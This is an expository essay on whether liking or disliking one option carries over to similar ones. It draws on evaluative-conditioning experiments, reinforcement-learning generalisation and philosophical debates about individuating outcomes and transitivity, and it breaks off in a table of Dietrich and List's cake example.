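# Whether liking one thing carries over to similar things: how evaluations transfer between objects and situations

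## What it means for an evaluation to transfer

People and machines that learn from experience have to judge things they have never tried. Suppose a diner orders the mushroom risotto at a restaurant new to her and finds it gluey and bland. She had planned to come back for the mushroom gnocchi. She might now expect less of only the risotto, of the gnocchi too, or of everything on the menu, including the lemon tart. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied versions of this question: when an agent comes to like or dislike one thing, does the change carry over to similar things, and how?

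An evaluation is how good or bad an agent takes something to be. It can appear as a rating, a choice or, in a machine, a learned estimate of reward. A preference compares two things, as when a diner ranks the gnocchi above, below or level with the tart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, in contrast to judgements of a single thing, such as "good". Utility is a numerical representation of preference. A function u represents the diner's ranking if u(A) > u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B, and any other function that keeps the same order represents it equally well. A ranking alone therefore doesn't show how much she prefers one dish to another.

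This can make carry-over hard to detect. Suppose the diner comes to like the risotto and the gnocchi less, by the same amount. Her ranking of the two doesn't change, so an observer who watched her choose only between them would conclude that her evaluations hadn't changed. To detect the change, the observer would have to see her choose between one of them and something else, such as the tart or dinner elsewhere.

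An evaluation transfers when a change in how someone evaluates one item changes how they evaluate another. The opposite is item-by-item valuation, in which learning about one item doesn't change the value of any other. *Lateral attitude change* (Glaser, Dickel and colleagues, 2015) calls the item that an influence targets the "focal object" and the related items "lateral objects". Here the risotto is the focal object and the gnocchi is a lateral object.

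Similarity is harder to define. A similarity function gives a number for how alike two items are, but somebody has to choose the function. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2025), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, recount a famous complaint that similarity is too flexible, since any two things are alike in endlessly many ways. Risotto and gnocchi share mushrooms and starch, but risotto and lemon tart also share a colour and perhaps a price. Psychologists have proposed a law that links similarity to how far a response spreads, but it can't predict anything without a measure of similarity. Before measuring similarity, we also need a rule of individuation, which determines whether tonight's risotto and next Tuesday's are two options or one.

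### Testing for transfer

Two similar things can get the same evaluation without any transfer, because they have the same merits. A diner who likes mushrooms may give a mushroom risotto and a mushroom gnocchi 60 out of 100 each, even if she tastes them on separate evenings and judges each strictly on its own. Across a hundred such diners, the two ratings would probably correlate strongly. But neither the matching scores nor the correlation shows what would happen to the second rating if the first one changed.

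The same difficulty affects even very large records of behaviour. In *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019) studied purchases from an online food delivery service and found that customers use similarity-based generalisation to pick restaurants. The preprint, *Exploration in the wild*, covers 195,333 customers and 1,613,967 orders. These findings are good evidence that a model that includes generalisation describes real choices well. But nobody assigned the good and bad meals at random, so a customer who moves from one Thai restaurant to another may be generalising from a good curry or may already have liked Thai food.

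An experiment can settle whether an evaluation transfers by changing the value of one item, leaving the others alone, and comparing ratings of those others with a control group's. In a hypothetical example, 200 diners rate three dishes, including a risotto, from the menu descriptions. Half of them, chosen at random, then get a botched risotto, and the other half get a decent one. Everyone rates all three dishes again. The numbers below are invented.

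| Dish | Botched risotto: before → after | Decent risotto: before → after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom risotto (focal) | 60 → 30 | 60 → 57 | −27 |
| Mushroom gnocchi (lateral, similar) | 58 → 46 | 58 → 54 | −8 |
| Lemon tart (lateral, dissimilar) | 70 → 65 | 70 → 67 | −2 |

The gnocchi's rating fell by 12 points among diners who got the botched risotto, but it also fell by 4 among those who did not, perhaps because they were full. The effect of the botched risotto on the gnocchi is therefore (46 − 58) − (54 − 58) = −8, about 30% of the 27-point effect on the risotto itself. The tart lost 2 points, which suggests that a bad main course slightly lowers people's opinion of the whole menu, and that only about 6 of the gnocchi's 8 points are due to its similarity to the risotto. Under pure item-by-item valuation, the last two rows would be zero, apart from noise.

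To test transfer, an intervention has to directly affect only the focal item. If the waiter announces that the kitchen makes all its sauces from powder, evaluations of the risotto and the gnocchi will both drop, but this doesn't test transfer because the announcement applies directly to both dishes.

Bohner, Elleringmann and colleagues (2020), in *Lateral Attitude Change*, ran a real experiment of this kind, using pictures of invented space aliens so that no participant would already have an opinion of them. The 201 participants, all women and mostly students, saw one alien followed eight times by pleasant photographs (such as a lake or a tropical beach) and another followed eight times by unpleasant ones (such as a waste deposit or a bird stuck in an oil spill). Psychologists call a change in liking produced this way evaluative conditioning. The women then saw six new aliens, three resembling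 the first alien and three resembling the second in skin colour, chin and ears, and rated all eight on a scale from −100 to +100.

The alien paired with pleasant photographs averaged +8.31 and the one paired with unpleasant photographs averaged −6.44, a gap of 14.75 points. The aliens that resembled them had never appeared with any photograph, but they averaged +14.89 and +3.42, a gap of 11.47 points, which is more than three quarters as large. The aliens' looks cannot explain these gaps, because the researchers swapped the pairings for half of the women, so each alien served as its own control.

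The figure of +3.42 shows why the comparison matters. On its own, this mildly favourable rating for the lookalikes of the disliked alien could easily be taken as proof that the dislike had not spread to them. The design lacks a group that saw no pairings, so the gap could come from liking that spread, dislike that spread, or both.

Two of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected a generalisation gradient, meaning that the effect would weaken as the lateral aliens grew less like the focal one, but the degree of similarity made no difference. A pilot group had rated the likeness of one set at between 6.72 and 4.37 on a nine-point scale, so the range may have been too narrow. They also expected what Glaser and colleagues call displacement, in which evaluations of the lateral objects change while the stated evaluation of the focal object does not. Displacement is a puzzle for any definition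 of transfer, since the supposed cause seems to be missing. The proposed explanation is that the person's automatic reaction to the focal object does change, but the person consciously rejects that change, and it appears in evaluations of the lateral objects instead. To produce displacement, Bohner and colleagues told half of the women to act as though they had never seen the pairings. The women's stated ratings of the focal aliens changed anyway, and no displacement appeared.

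Any study of transfer has to rule out perceptual error. A participant who mistakes a lookalike for the original will give it the original's rating, but this is more a failure to tell the two apart than a judgement about a second thing. Researchers disagree about how much of generalisation comes down to perception. *Beyond Dichotomies in Generalization Research* (Yu, Verheyen and Zaman, 2025) defends the importance of perception against critics who put more weight on a similarity-based rule that people apply at a higher level of thought.

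### Three kinds of generalisation

A positive test shows that a change spread, and leaves open how. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, separate three kinds of generalisation:

- In similarity-based generalisation, information passes between things that share features, as when Pavlov's dogs salivated at sounds that resembled the bell they had learned about.
- In rule-based generalisation, the learner applies an explicit rule to a new case, for instance by responding only to whether the thing is red.
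- In relational generalisation, information passes along a learned association between things that need not look or sound alike: dogs that had met a light and a bell together, and then received shocks with the bell alone, came to respond to the light as well.

People can make opposite predictions from the same experience, depending on whether they rely on similarity or a rule. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Shanks and Darby in which participants learned which foods, served alone or in pairs, caused an allergic reaction. The outcomes followed a hidden rule that foods had the opposite effect in combination from the one they had alone. Participants then judged a new pair of foods that had each caused a reaction alone. Some went by similarity and predicted a reaction, while others had noticed the rule and predicted that the pair was safe.

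Different mechanisms can produce the same kind of generalisation. The diner may have revised her view of gnocchi at the first bad mouthful of risotto, or she may have stored a memory of the risotto and consulted it only when someone asked her about gnocchi, and her rating would be the same either way. Taylor and colleagues warn against inferring the mechanism from the behaviour. They also note that terms differ between fields, with some researchers reserving "generalisation" for the similarity-based kind and calling the relational kind "transfer". Transfer, defined as a causal link between two evaluations, covers all three.

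### Three senses of "independent"

Writers on this subject often describe values as independent, and they mean at least three different things by it.

One sense of transfer concerns learning, and this is the sense used in item-by-item valuation. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), about programs that learn from reward by trial and error, gives a clear example in a passage reproduced in the study notes *notes on reinforcement learning approximate p1* (2019). If a program keeps a table with one value for each situation, updating one entry doesn't affect the others. Suppose the risotto has a value of 60, the meal gives a reward of 20, and the program moves the risotto's entry halfway towards that result. The risotto's value becomes 60 + 0.5 × (20 − 60) = 40, and the gnocchi's stays at 58. If the program instead computes its values from far fewer weights than there are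 situations, changing one weight changes many values at once. The textbook section *13.9 RL with Generalization* says that in the basic form of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, the learner "memorizes, but does not generalize".

A group of an option's attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the agent's ranking of the group's possible levels stays the same however the remaining attributes are set. Price meets this condition for someone who prefers a low price to a high one whatever the dish, but wine doesn't for someone who wants red with steak and white with sole. If there are at least three attributes and every group of them meets the condition, then under some technical conditions a sum can represent the agent's preferences: u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

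Whether a person's utilities are additive does not determine how far what they learn about one thing transfers to others. A diner with additive utilities may transfer a great deal. If a bad risotto lowers the value she puts on mushrooms, every mushroom dish on the menu becomes less appealing to her. Someone who values a wine differently depending on whether it comes with fish might learn about each combination separately, with no transfer.

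The remaining sense of transfer is whether an evaluation holds when the other available options change. In economics, the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that an agent's choice between two options not depend on the other options in the set. A related condition, property alpha, requires that an option chosen from a large set also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Erna, a polite dinner guest. Offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing, she takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. One can reply that an apple that is the only fruit left and an apple beside an orange are different options, which brings back the problem of individuation.

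Real diners violate this sort of independence even when etiquette plays no part. Otto, Devine and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, inferred 53,118 restaurant choices from Yelp reviews and compared each restaurant with others of its type in the same neighbourhood. The better the average restaurant in the set, the less often people went to the top-rated one. Even among people who picked one of the best two, the split between those two depended on the quality of the worse restaurants. In a laboratory follow-up with 62 participants, the satisfaction people expected from a given restaurant fell by roughly 2.7 points on a 100-point scale for each extra star in its neighbours' average rating. On Yelp, however, diners rated restaurants slightly higher when the neighbours were better. Otto and colleagues suggest that diners rate a meal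 relative to their expectations, which good neighbours had lowered.

Contrast can hide transfer in a test. A botched risotto may make the gnocchi look worse by association and better by contrast, so a diner who rates the gnocchi with the full menu in front of her might show no change even though both effects are present. Bohner and colleagues had participants rate each alien individually, which probably reduces the problem, though participants could still remember the others.

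### Whether people transfer, and whether they should

All of the experiments above address the descriptive question of whether people transfer evaluations. Whether they should is a normative question, and the answer depends on why the risotto was bad. If the kitchen is careless, the diner has reason to expect less of every dish. If the mushrooms were stale, the diner has reason to avoid the gnocchi and order the tart. If the cook was called away from the stove just that once, the diner has learned almost nothing about any other dish. The usual axioms of rational preference do not decide between these cases. Transitivity, for example, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. This constrains a ranking at one moment, but not how news about A should change the value of B.

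How evaluations do transfer can differ greatly from how they should. A photograph of an oil spill carries no information about the merits of a green alien, let alone those of a second alien with similar ears, yet it changed participants' ratings of both.

Designers of learning systems must also decide how much transfer to build in. They can hardly avoid it altogether because, as Wu and colleagues point out, no biological or artificial agent can try every possible action in most real settings, and the board game Go has far more possible positions than the known universe has atoms. A table with one entry per position would lack a useful estimate for nearly all of them. But a system that applies its value estimates to new cases also carries over their errors, and Taylor and colleagues note that in image classification and robot manipulation, even small variations in the data can cause a significant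 drop in performance. Designers also cannot simply copy the amount of transfer seen in experiments on people. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) conclude that current AI systems use the same generalisation mechanisms as humans but differ in how they abstract patterns and apply them to unfamiliar objects, often doing better than humans and sometimes worse.

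## Deciding which options count as the same

Suppose a diner would rather have mushroom risotto than gnocchi tonight, but gnocchi than risotto next Tuesday. If each dish counts as the same option on both evenings, she has reversed her preference. If each dish counts as a different option on each evening, she is ranking four options and hasn't reversed any preference. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, offers little help in choosing between these descriptions.

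### How much the axioms leave open

Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, describes the core of the subject as a set of theorems connecting rational preferences to functions with certain structural properties. The most basic conditions on preferences are completeness and transitivity, neither of which refers to what the options are like. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. If they are also transitive, she can rank all her options from best to worst, with ties allowed.

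A ranking can be complete and transitive even if it is arbitrary. Suppose someone writes an arbitrary number beside each of 100 dishes and ranks the dishes by their numbers. The ranking is complete because one can compare any two numbers, and transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive. If two of the dishes are risottos that differ by a single grain of salt, one can get 100 and the other 0, with the remaining 98 dishes in between, and the ranking is still complete and transitive. The same is true of every possible ordering of the dishes. Leaving ties aside, the two risottos are next to each other in only 2 × 99! of the 100! orderings, or one in fifty.

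Anyone who thinks the two risottos belong close together therefore needs a further assumption. Economists often assume continuity: if a series of options gets ever closer to x, and every option in the series is at least as good as y, then x is at least as good as y too. But this requires a measure of how close options are, and it rules out nothing on a finite menu, where no endless series of different dishes can approach any dish. Even with infinitely many options, continuity excludes only sudden jumps, so the diner's enjoyment can still fall arbitrarily steeply with each extra milligram of salt.

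Some philosophers regard this permissiveness as a virtue. They call themselves moderate Humeans, after David Hume, who wrote in 1740 that a person could prefer the end of the whole world to a scratched finger without going against reason. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) explains their position that a preference is irrational on its own only if it depends on a false belief, and that beyond this, rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. On this view, a passionate preference about one grain of salt is odd but not irrational.

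### Maurice and his two ways of staying at home

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that moderate Humeans can't even require preferences to be consistent. His argument relies on the case of a character named Maurice, which Filipović (2024) retells in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*.

Maurice would rather stay at home (H) than visit Rome (R), because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering (M), because mountaineering frightens him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think choosing Rome over mountaineering is cowardly, because he sees it as cultured. If ≻ means "ranks above", his preferences are H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H. No utility function can represent this cycle, since the utility of staying at home would have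 to be greater than itself.

Maurice doesn't sound irrational, though. He can explain each of his choices, and the cycle arises only because cowardice matters in just one of the three comparisons. The usual defence, which philosophers call reindividuation, treats "home" as two outcomes: staying at home after turning down Rome (Hᵣ) and staying at home after turning down mountaineering (Hₘ). His preferences then form an ordinary ranking, Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ, which the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent, so the cycle disappears without any change in his choices.

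Amartya Sen gave a similar case in 1993, which Mamou also discusses. A host lets her guest pick one of two fruits and keeps the other for herself. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. This gives the cycle big apple ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple. We can again remove the cycle by splitting an outcome, treating a big apple that leaves the host with an orange as different from a big apple that leaves her with the small one. This split seems easier to defend than Maurice's, because the host ends up with a different fruit, whereas Maurice's evening on the sofa is the same either way.

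### Why free splitting leaves transitivity empty

Broome asked of such splitting, "Where will it all end?" Filipović shows that it can also remove a cycle that has no sensible basis. An investor, Herb, is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and cares only about getting a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, just because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but feels fine about it when the alternative is Renault. Herb can copy Maurice's defence and remove his cycle by splitting Fiat into Fᵣ (Fiat when the alternative is Renault) and Fᵥ (Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen), which gives Fᵣ ≻ R ≻ V ≻ Fᵥ.

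The trick works for any pattern of choices between pairs. If we label each option with the alternative it is up against, three options A, B and C become six: A against B, B against A, B against C, C against B, A against C, and C against A. Each of the six appears in exactly one choice. Transitivity applies only when the same option appears in two comparisons, as B does when someone prefers A to B and B to C, so no choices among the relabelled options can violate it. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem. It is especially serious for moderate Humeans, who accept no requirement of rationality other than consistency.

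In 1952, the economist Paul Samuelson raised a similar worry about an axiom for choices under uncertainty. He wrote that if he answered every counterexample by moving to a space with more dimensions, people could fairly call his theories "irrefutable and meaningless". Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, reviews several attempts to limit how finely theorists may split outcomes. Maurice Allais allowed outcomes to differ only in money, Mark Machina allowed physically observable differences, and Sen allowed any difference in the real world outside the mind. Faria finds all of these too restrictive. Allais's limit would forbid splitting even the big apple, since no money is involved. Sen's handles the fruit easily but is awkward for Broome's Maurice, because his refusal happened in the world but his shame about it is in his mind.

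### Broome's two remedies

Broome proposed to limit splitting by asking which preferences are rational. Under his principle of individuation by justifiers, two outcomes count as distinct if and only if they differ by a justifier, which is a difference that would make it rational to prefer one to the other. His other remedy lets people split outcomes as finely as they like but adds rational requirements of indifference, under which they must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ by a justifier.

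Both remedies lead to the same verdict. Suppose there is nothing cowardly about staying at home, and Hᵣ and Hₘ differ in no other way that matters. Under the principle of individuation, they are a single outcome, H, so Maurice's preferences form the original cycle again. Under a requirement of indifference, they remain two outcomes, but Maurice must not prefer either to the other. His ranking Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ implies, by transitivity, that he prefers Hᵣ to Hₘ, so he is again irrational. If staying at home really is cowardly, he has a justifier and his preferences are rational. According to Mamou, Broome suspended judgement on whether Maurice is rational.

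Broome argued that a Humean can accept neither remedy. Requiring indifference between Hᵣ and Hₘ condemns a particular preference even if it is consistent with all of Maurice's others, and Humeans hold that rationality never does this. The principle of individuation has the same fault, because we have to know which preferences are rational before we can count the outcomes. In "Can a Humean be moderate?" (1993, reprinted in *Ethics out of Economics*, 1999), Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean allows any pattern of preferences.

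Both remedies depend on knowing what counts as a justifier, which can be hard to decide. In Broome's theory, a justifier is a fact that changes how good an outcome is, and cowardice is a fairly clear example. Filipović alters the story to give a less clear one, in which Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether the silliness makes staying at home a worse outcome, we need to know whether Maurice can rationally care about it, but justifiers were supposed to determine that. If silliness counts, it isn't obvious why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen should not. But Maurice can reasonably ask what he gains by ignoring something that matters to him if we exclude it.

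The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raises a related objection, reported in *Decision Theory and Rationality* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He argues that if decision theory is about which outcomes are better rather than what people prefer, it can't guide action, because people cannot use the betterness relation in practical reasoning.

### Three attempts to rescue the Humean

In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier writes that Humeanism "has very strong attractions", and he tries to save it without telling Maurice what to care about. His proposal relies on preferences between outcomes that nobody could ever choose between. Maurice can't choose between Hᵣ and mountaineering, because Hᵣ is staying at home when the alternative is Rome. But he can imagine the choice and ask himself whether he would prefer home to mountaineering if staying home weren't cowardly. He ranks Hᵣ above Rome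 and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to answer yes. He is irrational if he answers no, or if cowardice never mattered to him and he simply hadn't noticed the cycle in his preferences. Transitivity now constrains these imagined preferences, which gives it some content again.

Filipović objects that Herb can pass the same test. Herb would quite plausibly prefer Fiat-beside-Renault to Volkswagen, and we could imagine him having any other preferences he needs to pass, but his choices would be just as circular. Mamou objects that people who ought to pass the test can also fail it. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but she prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because going to Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed. Nothing in her story suggests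 that she would prefer Hᵣ to mountaineering. Mamou adds a third character, Alanis, who is just like Mauricette except that she happens to prefer Hᵣ to mountaineering, and so passes for a reason that doesn't explain her cycle.

Mauricette seems a weaker counterexample if we split Rome, the outcome she sees in two ways, into two. She would presumably prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home, as transitivity requires. Mamou allows that Dreier could extend the test to all such comparisons, but thinks it implausible that people must work through a set of impossible choices before deciding how to describe their options.

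It is also unclear what an imagined preference is. In his introduction to *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome adopts a definition common in economics books, that a person prefers A to B if she would choose A over B given the choice. On this definition it's hard to make sense of a preference between Hᵣ and mountaineering, or of the indifference between Hᵣ and Hₘ that Broome's own remedy may require. But standard theory already includes preferences over options that are nearly as strange. Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, assumes that for every outcome there is an act that produces it whatever happens. Faria points out that fine splitting makes this assumption much harder to accept. If an outcome includes the anxiety of a gamble, there must be an act that produces that anxiety in every case, even though the act involves no gamble.

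Philip Pettit, in a 1991 paper that both Faria and Mamou discuss, starts from the reasons people want things. He argues that we desire outcomes for the properties we think they have. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him, so the same outcome attracts him under one property and puts him off under another. On Pettit's view, outcomes differ only if they differ in properties that the agent cares about. Maurice cares about cowardice and may therefore split "home". (Franz Dietrich and Christian List have since built a formal theory of preference on a similar idea.)

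Pettit accepts that decision theory then can't stand alone, because it needs everyday psychology to identify the properties people care about. Mamou thinks Pettit gives too little support for this reliance on psychology. Filipović doubts that the view can serve as a theory of practical rationality, since Pettit concludes that decision theory isn't practical. The criterion also doesn't stop Herb, who does care whether Volkswagen is the alternative to Fiat.

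Mamou denies that emptiness is decision theory's problem. Textbook examples in which someone bets on the colour of a ball from an urn, with only sums of money listed as outcomes, rely on the assumption that she cares only about money. If she also liked red balls for their own sake, the list would be wrong. In general, Mamou argues, we can apply the theory only if we assume that the description of the options includes everything relevant to the agent. Maurice can't claim this for both of his descriptions. He is irrational if home, Rome and mountaineering cover everything he cares about, but rational if he needs four outcomes. We can use decision theory to assess him under either description, but we need a separate theory of representation to choose between them. Mamou calls for such a theory but does not supply one.

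Mamou applies the point to a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. Yet most also preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. The two sure options are identical in numbers of deaths, and so are the two gambles. But the participants are inconsistent only if "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome to them, which needs a separate argument.

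One might hope to avoid the problem by using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of an option doesn't depend on how we divide it up. The desirability of staying at home is a weighted average of the desirabilities of its two forms:

Des(H) = P(not cowardly | H) × Des(H and not cowardly) + P(cowardly | H) × Des(H and cowardly)

Suppose, for illustration, that home without cowardice is worth 90, Rome 60, mountaineering 40 and home with cowardice 10. If staying at home has a 25% chance of being cowardly, it is worth 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70 and beats Rome. At 50%, it is worth 50 and loses to Rome. The value of "home" must lie between the values of its two forms, but the formula doesn't limit how far apart those values can be. As Mamou points out, Maurice can still object that "home" alone never described the choice he faced.

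The weakness of Mamou's own solution is that Herb can use it too. The alternative to Fiat is highly relevant to him, so a full description of what he cares about would count Fiat as two different options. Filipović argues that any theory of representation strict enough to stop Herb from doing this would have to overrule what he finds relevant, and that theory alone would then be what stops him. Mamou concedes that Humeanism might still fail at this earlier stage, when people settle on a description. It also isn't clear that anyone could finish such a description. *Rational Powers in Action II*, a blog post about instrumental rationality, discusses someone who prefers apples to pears. Perhaps she really prefers fresh apples to pears, but she might still choose a succulent pear over a dry, low-quality fresh apple. The post's author expects to find an exception however finely we specify the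 preference.

### Filipović's case against splitting

Filipović thinks that any limit on splitting faces one of two problems. If the agent's own concerns determine which outcomes are different, the limit is too weak. Someone with cyclical preferences usually has a reason for ranking an option high in one comparison and low in another, and that reason is enough to split the option and remove the cycle. Banning reasons that merely mention the alternative doesn't help much. Herb could decide that Italian car shares will do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War, and apply this only when he compares Fiat with Volkswagen. If something besides the agent's concerns determines which outcomes are different, somebody has to supply a theory of which concerns are good ones, and rationality is no longer just consistency.

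Philosophers often defend transitivity with a "money pump", a series of trades that drains money from anyone with cyclical preferences. Filipović argues that this defence fails once we split outcomes. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a dealer one euro to swap it for a trip to Rome, and another euro to give up Rome and stay at home. The dealer then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third euro for the trip. He is back where he started and three euros poorer, even though his preferences over the four split outcomes are transitive.

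Broome dismissed such deals as sharp practice, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, because the dealer's new offer turns Hᵣ into Hₘ. Filipović replies that the dealer has no knowledge that Maurice lacks. The reply seems right as an objection to this defence of transitivity. If transitive preferences over split outcomes don't protect people from such deals, the possibility of being offered one gives people no reason to have those preferences.

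Filipović therefore proposes defining options as things that a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives, so staying at home is one option, whatever Maurice turned down. An option's history can still matter. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are different options because they differ whatever else was available, and a person can prefer an original to its duplicate for the same reason. On this definition, Maurice's preferences are really cyclical, and Filipović accepts that they can be rational. Transitivity holds in some domains, but it need not hold where people rank options by several characteristics and some of these matter only in particular comparisons. In those cases, people might use another rule, such as taking the first acceptable option. Under that rule, if Maurice finds all three options acceptable, he takes whichever comes first and never starts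 trading in a circle with the dealer.

Filipović presents this as a brief draft and leaves the question of which rules suit which situations to later work. The suggested rule also ignores Maurice's preferences. If all three options are acceptable, he takes the first one offered, regardless of his boredom, his fear and his horror of cowardice. Still, tolerating cycles may do little harm in practice. Filipović cites a review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had fallen victim to a money pump.

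### Two plates of the same risotto

Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ only in what he turned down. Similar dishes on a menu usually differ in some feature of the dishes themselves, and a diner can choose between them directly. Suppose a restaurant serves the same risotto on a blue or white plate, and a diner ranks the risotto on the blue plate first on the whole menu and the one on the white plate last. The table shows how each view applies to this diner, Maurice and Herb.

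| View | Risotto on a blue or a white plate | Home instead of Rome or of mountaineering | Fiat instead of Renault or of Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broome | She may rank them apart only if the colour makes a preference rational | Maurice may rank them apart if staying at home really is cowardly | Herb probably has to be indifferent |
| Dreier | She may rank them apart | Maurice may, if his imagined preferences fit | Herb may, if his imagined preferences fit |
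| Pettit | She may, if she cares about the colour | Maurice may, because he cares about cowardice | Herb may, if he cares about the alternative |
| Mamou | She may, if a full description of what matters to her includes the colour | Maurice may, if a full description includes cowardice | Herb may, unless a theory of representation forbids it |
| Filipović | These are two options, and she may rank them apart | This is one option, and Maurice's cycle can be rational | This is one option, and Herb's single aim makes his cycle harder to defend |

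Only Broome's remedies could require the diner to treat the two plates alike even if she is inclined not to. That requirement would also affect how her preferences change. Suppose the colour gives her no reason to prefer either plate, so she must be indifferent between them, and she starts out preferring the risotto on either plate to the gnocchi. After a bad meal from the blue plate, she prefers the gnocchi to the blue-plate risotto. If she must still be indifferent between the plates, then by transitivity she must now prefer the gnocchi to the white-plate risotto too.

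The requirement guarantees that her two evaluations end up equal, but not that there is transfer in the causal sense, because she could revise each one separately. It also stops applying if the meal gives her a reason to distinguish the plates, such as the blue glaze making the food taste of metal. Without any such requirement, she can come to dislike the risotto on the blue plate, move the same risotto on the white plate to the top of her ranking, and still satisfy completeness and transitivity.

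## Valuing options through their properties

On one view, people care about properties, and options get their value from the properties they have. When someone's attitude to a property changes, so does the value they place on every option that has it. Suppose the diner who ranks a risotto first on a blue plate and last on a white one likes risotto for its mushrooms and cream. Both plates hold the same amount of each, so she has the same reasons to want either, and anything that puts her off mushrooms will put her off both.

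In economics, Kelvin Lancaster developed the idea in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976, first published in 1966). He assumed that goods have characteristics in fixed proportions and that consumers have preferences over these characteristics, not the goods themselves. Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, linked this to consumer researchers' "multi-attribute" models, which also describe a product along several dimensions.

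### Adding up the properties

In its simplest form, multi-attribute utility theory gives an option x the value

u(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x)

where aₖ(x) is how much of property k the option has, and wₖ is how much the agent values each unit of it. This is a special case of additive utility, so it fits only people whose preferences meet the independence condition described earlier.

Suppose one job pays $12,000 a month with 20 days of holiday, and another pays $15,000 with 10 days. If a dollar of monthly pay is worth 1 and a day of holiday is worth w, the jobs are worth 12,000 + 20w and 15,000 + 10w, so the first is better if w is more than 300. Someone whose w rises from 200 to 400 will switch from preferring the second job to preferring the first. She will also value the second job more than before, at 19,000 instead of 17,000. In general, if wₖ changes by Δ, u(x) changes by Δ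 times aₖ(x), so when w rises, a job with twice the holiday gains twice as much value and a job with no holiday gains none.

A change in a weight isn't transfer by itself, because it affects all the options directly, like the waiter's announcement about powdered sauces. For transfer, an experience with one option has to change the weight, and the new weight then has to change the value of other options. The formula covers only the second step. In the first step, people who have eaten a bad dish have to decide which of its properties made it bad.

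Suppose a diner values mushrooms at 30, cream at 20, lemon at 35 and pastry at 25. She expects a mushroom risotto to be worth 50, but it turns out to be worth only 30. The table shows how she would then value four dishes, depending on what she blames for the shortfall.

| What she blames | Mushroom risotto | Mushroom tart | Lemon cream | Lemon tart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the meal) | 50 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
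| Mushrooms, now worth 10 | 30 | 35 | 55 | 60 |
| Cream, now worth 0 | 30 | 55 | 35 | 60 |
| Both, now worth 20 and 10 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 60 |

She has the same meal in every case, but the mushroom tart can lose 20 points, 10 points or none, depending on how she divides the blame between the mushrooms and the cream. Only the lemon tart, which has neither, always keeps its value. Additive utility gives no rule for dividing the blame, but a program that learns values from shared features needs one.

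### Letting the list of properties vary

The additive formula uses a fixed list of properties. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, allow the list to change from one situation to the next. In their model, each option has or lacks properties such as being vegetarian or fat-free, and the agent focuses on only some of these at a time. They call the properties the agent focuses on "motivationally salient", and the set of them, M, is the agent's motivational state. Someone who has had gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. The model doesn't explain which properties become salient when. Dietrich and List regard that as a question for psychology.

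The other ingredient is a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. If M(x) is the set of salient properties that x has, the agent's preferences are property-based if one weighing relation, ≥, produces her preferences in every motivational state:

x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

Here x ≽ y means that she likes x at least as much as y. The weighing relation stays the same while M varies, so her preferences can change without any change in how she weighs combinations of properties. She need not be aware of the weighing relation, which may be only a disposition to prefer some combinations to others.

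Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes, which are either sweet or not (call the latter "plain") and either healthy or not. The agent's weighing relation is {sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > ∅, where ∅ means having no salient properties. This single ranking of four combinations produces a different ranking of the cakes in each motivational state (∼ means that she is indifferent):

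| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| None | All four level |
| Sweet | Sweet healthy ∼ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain healthy ∼ plain unhealthy |
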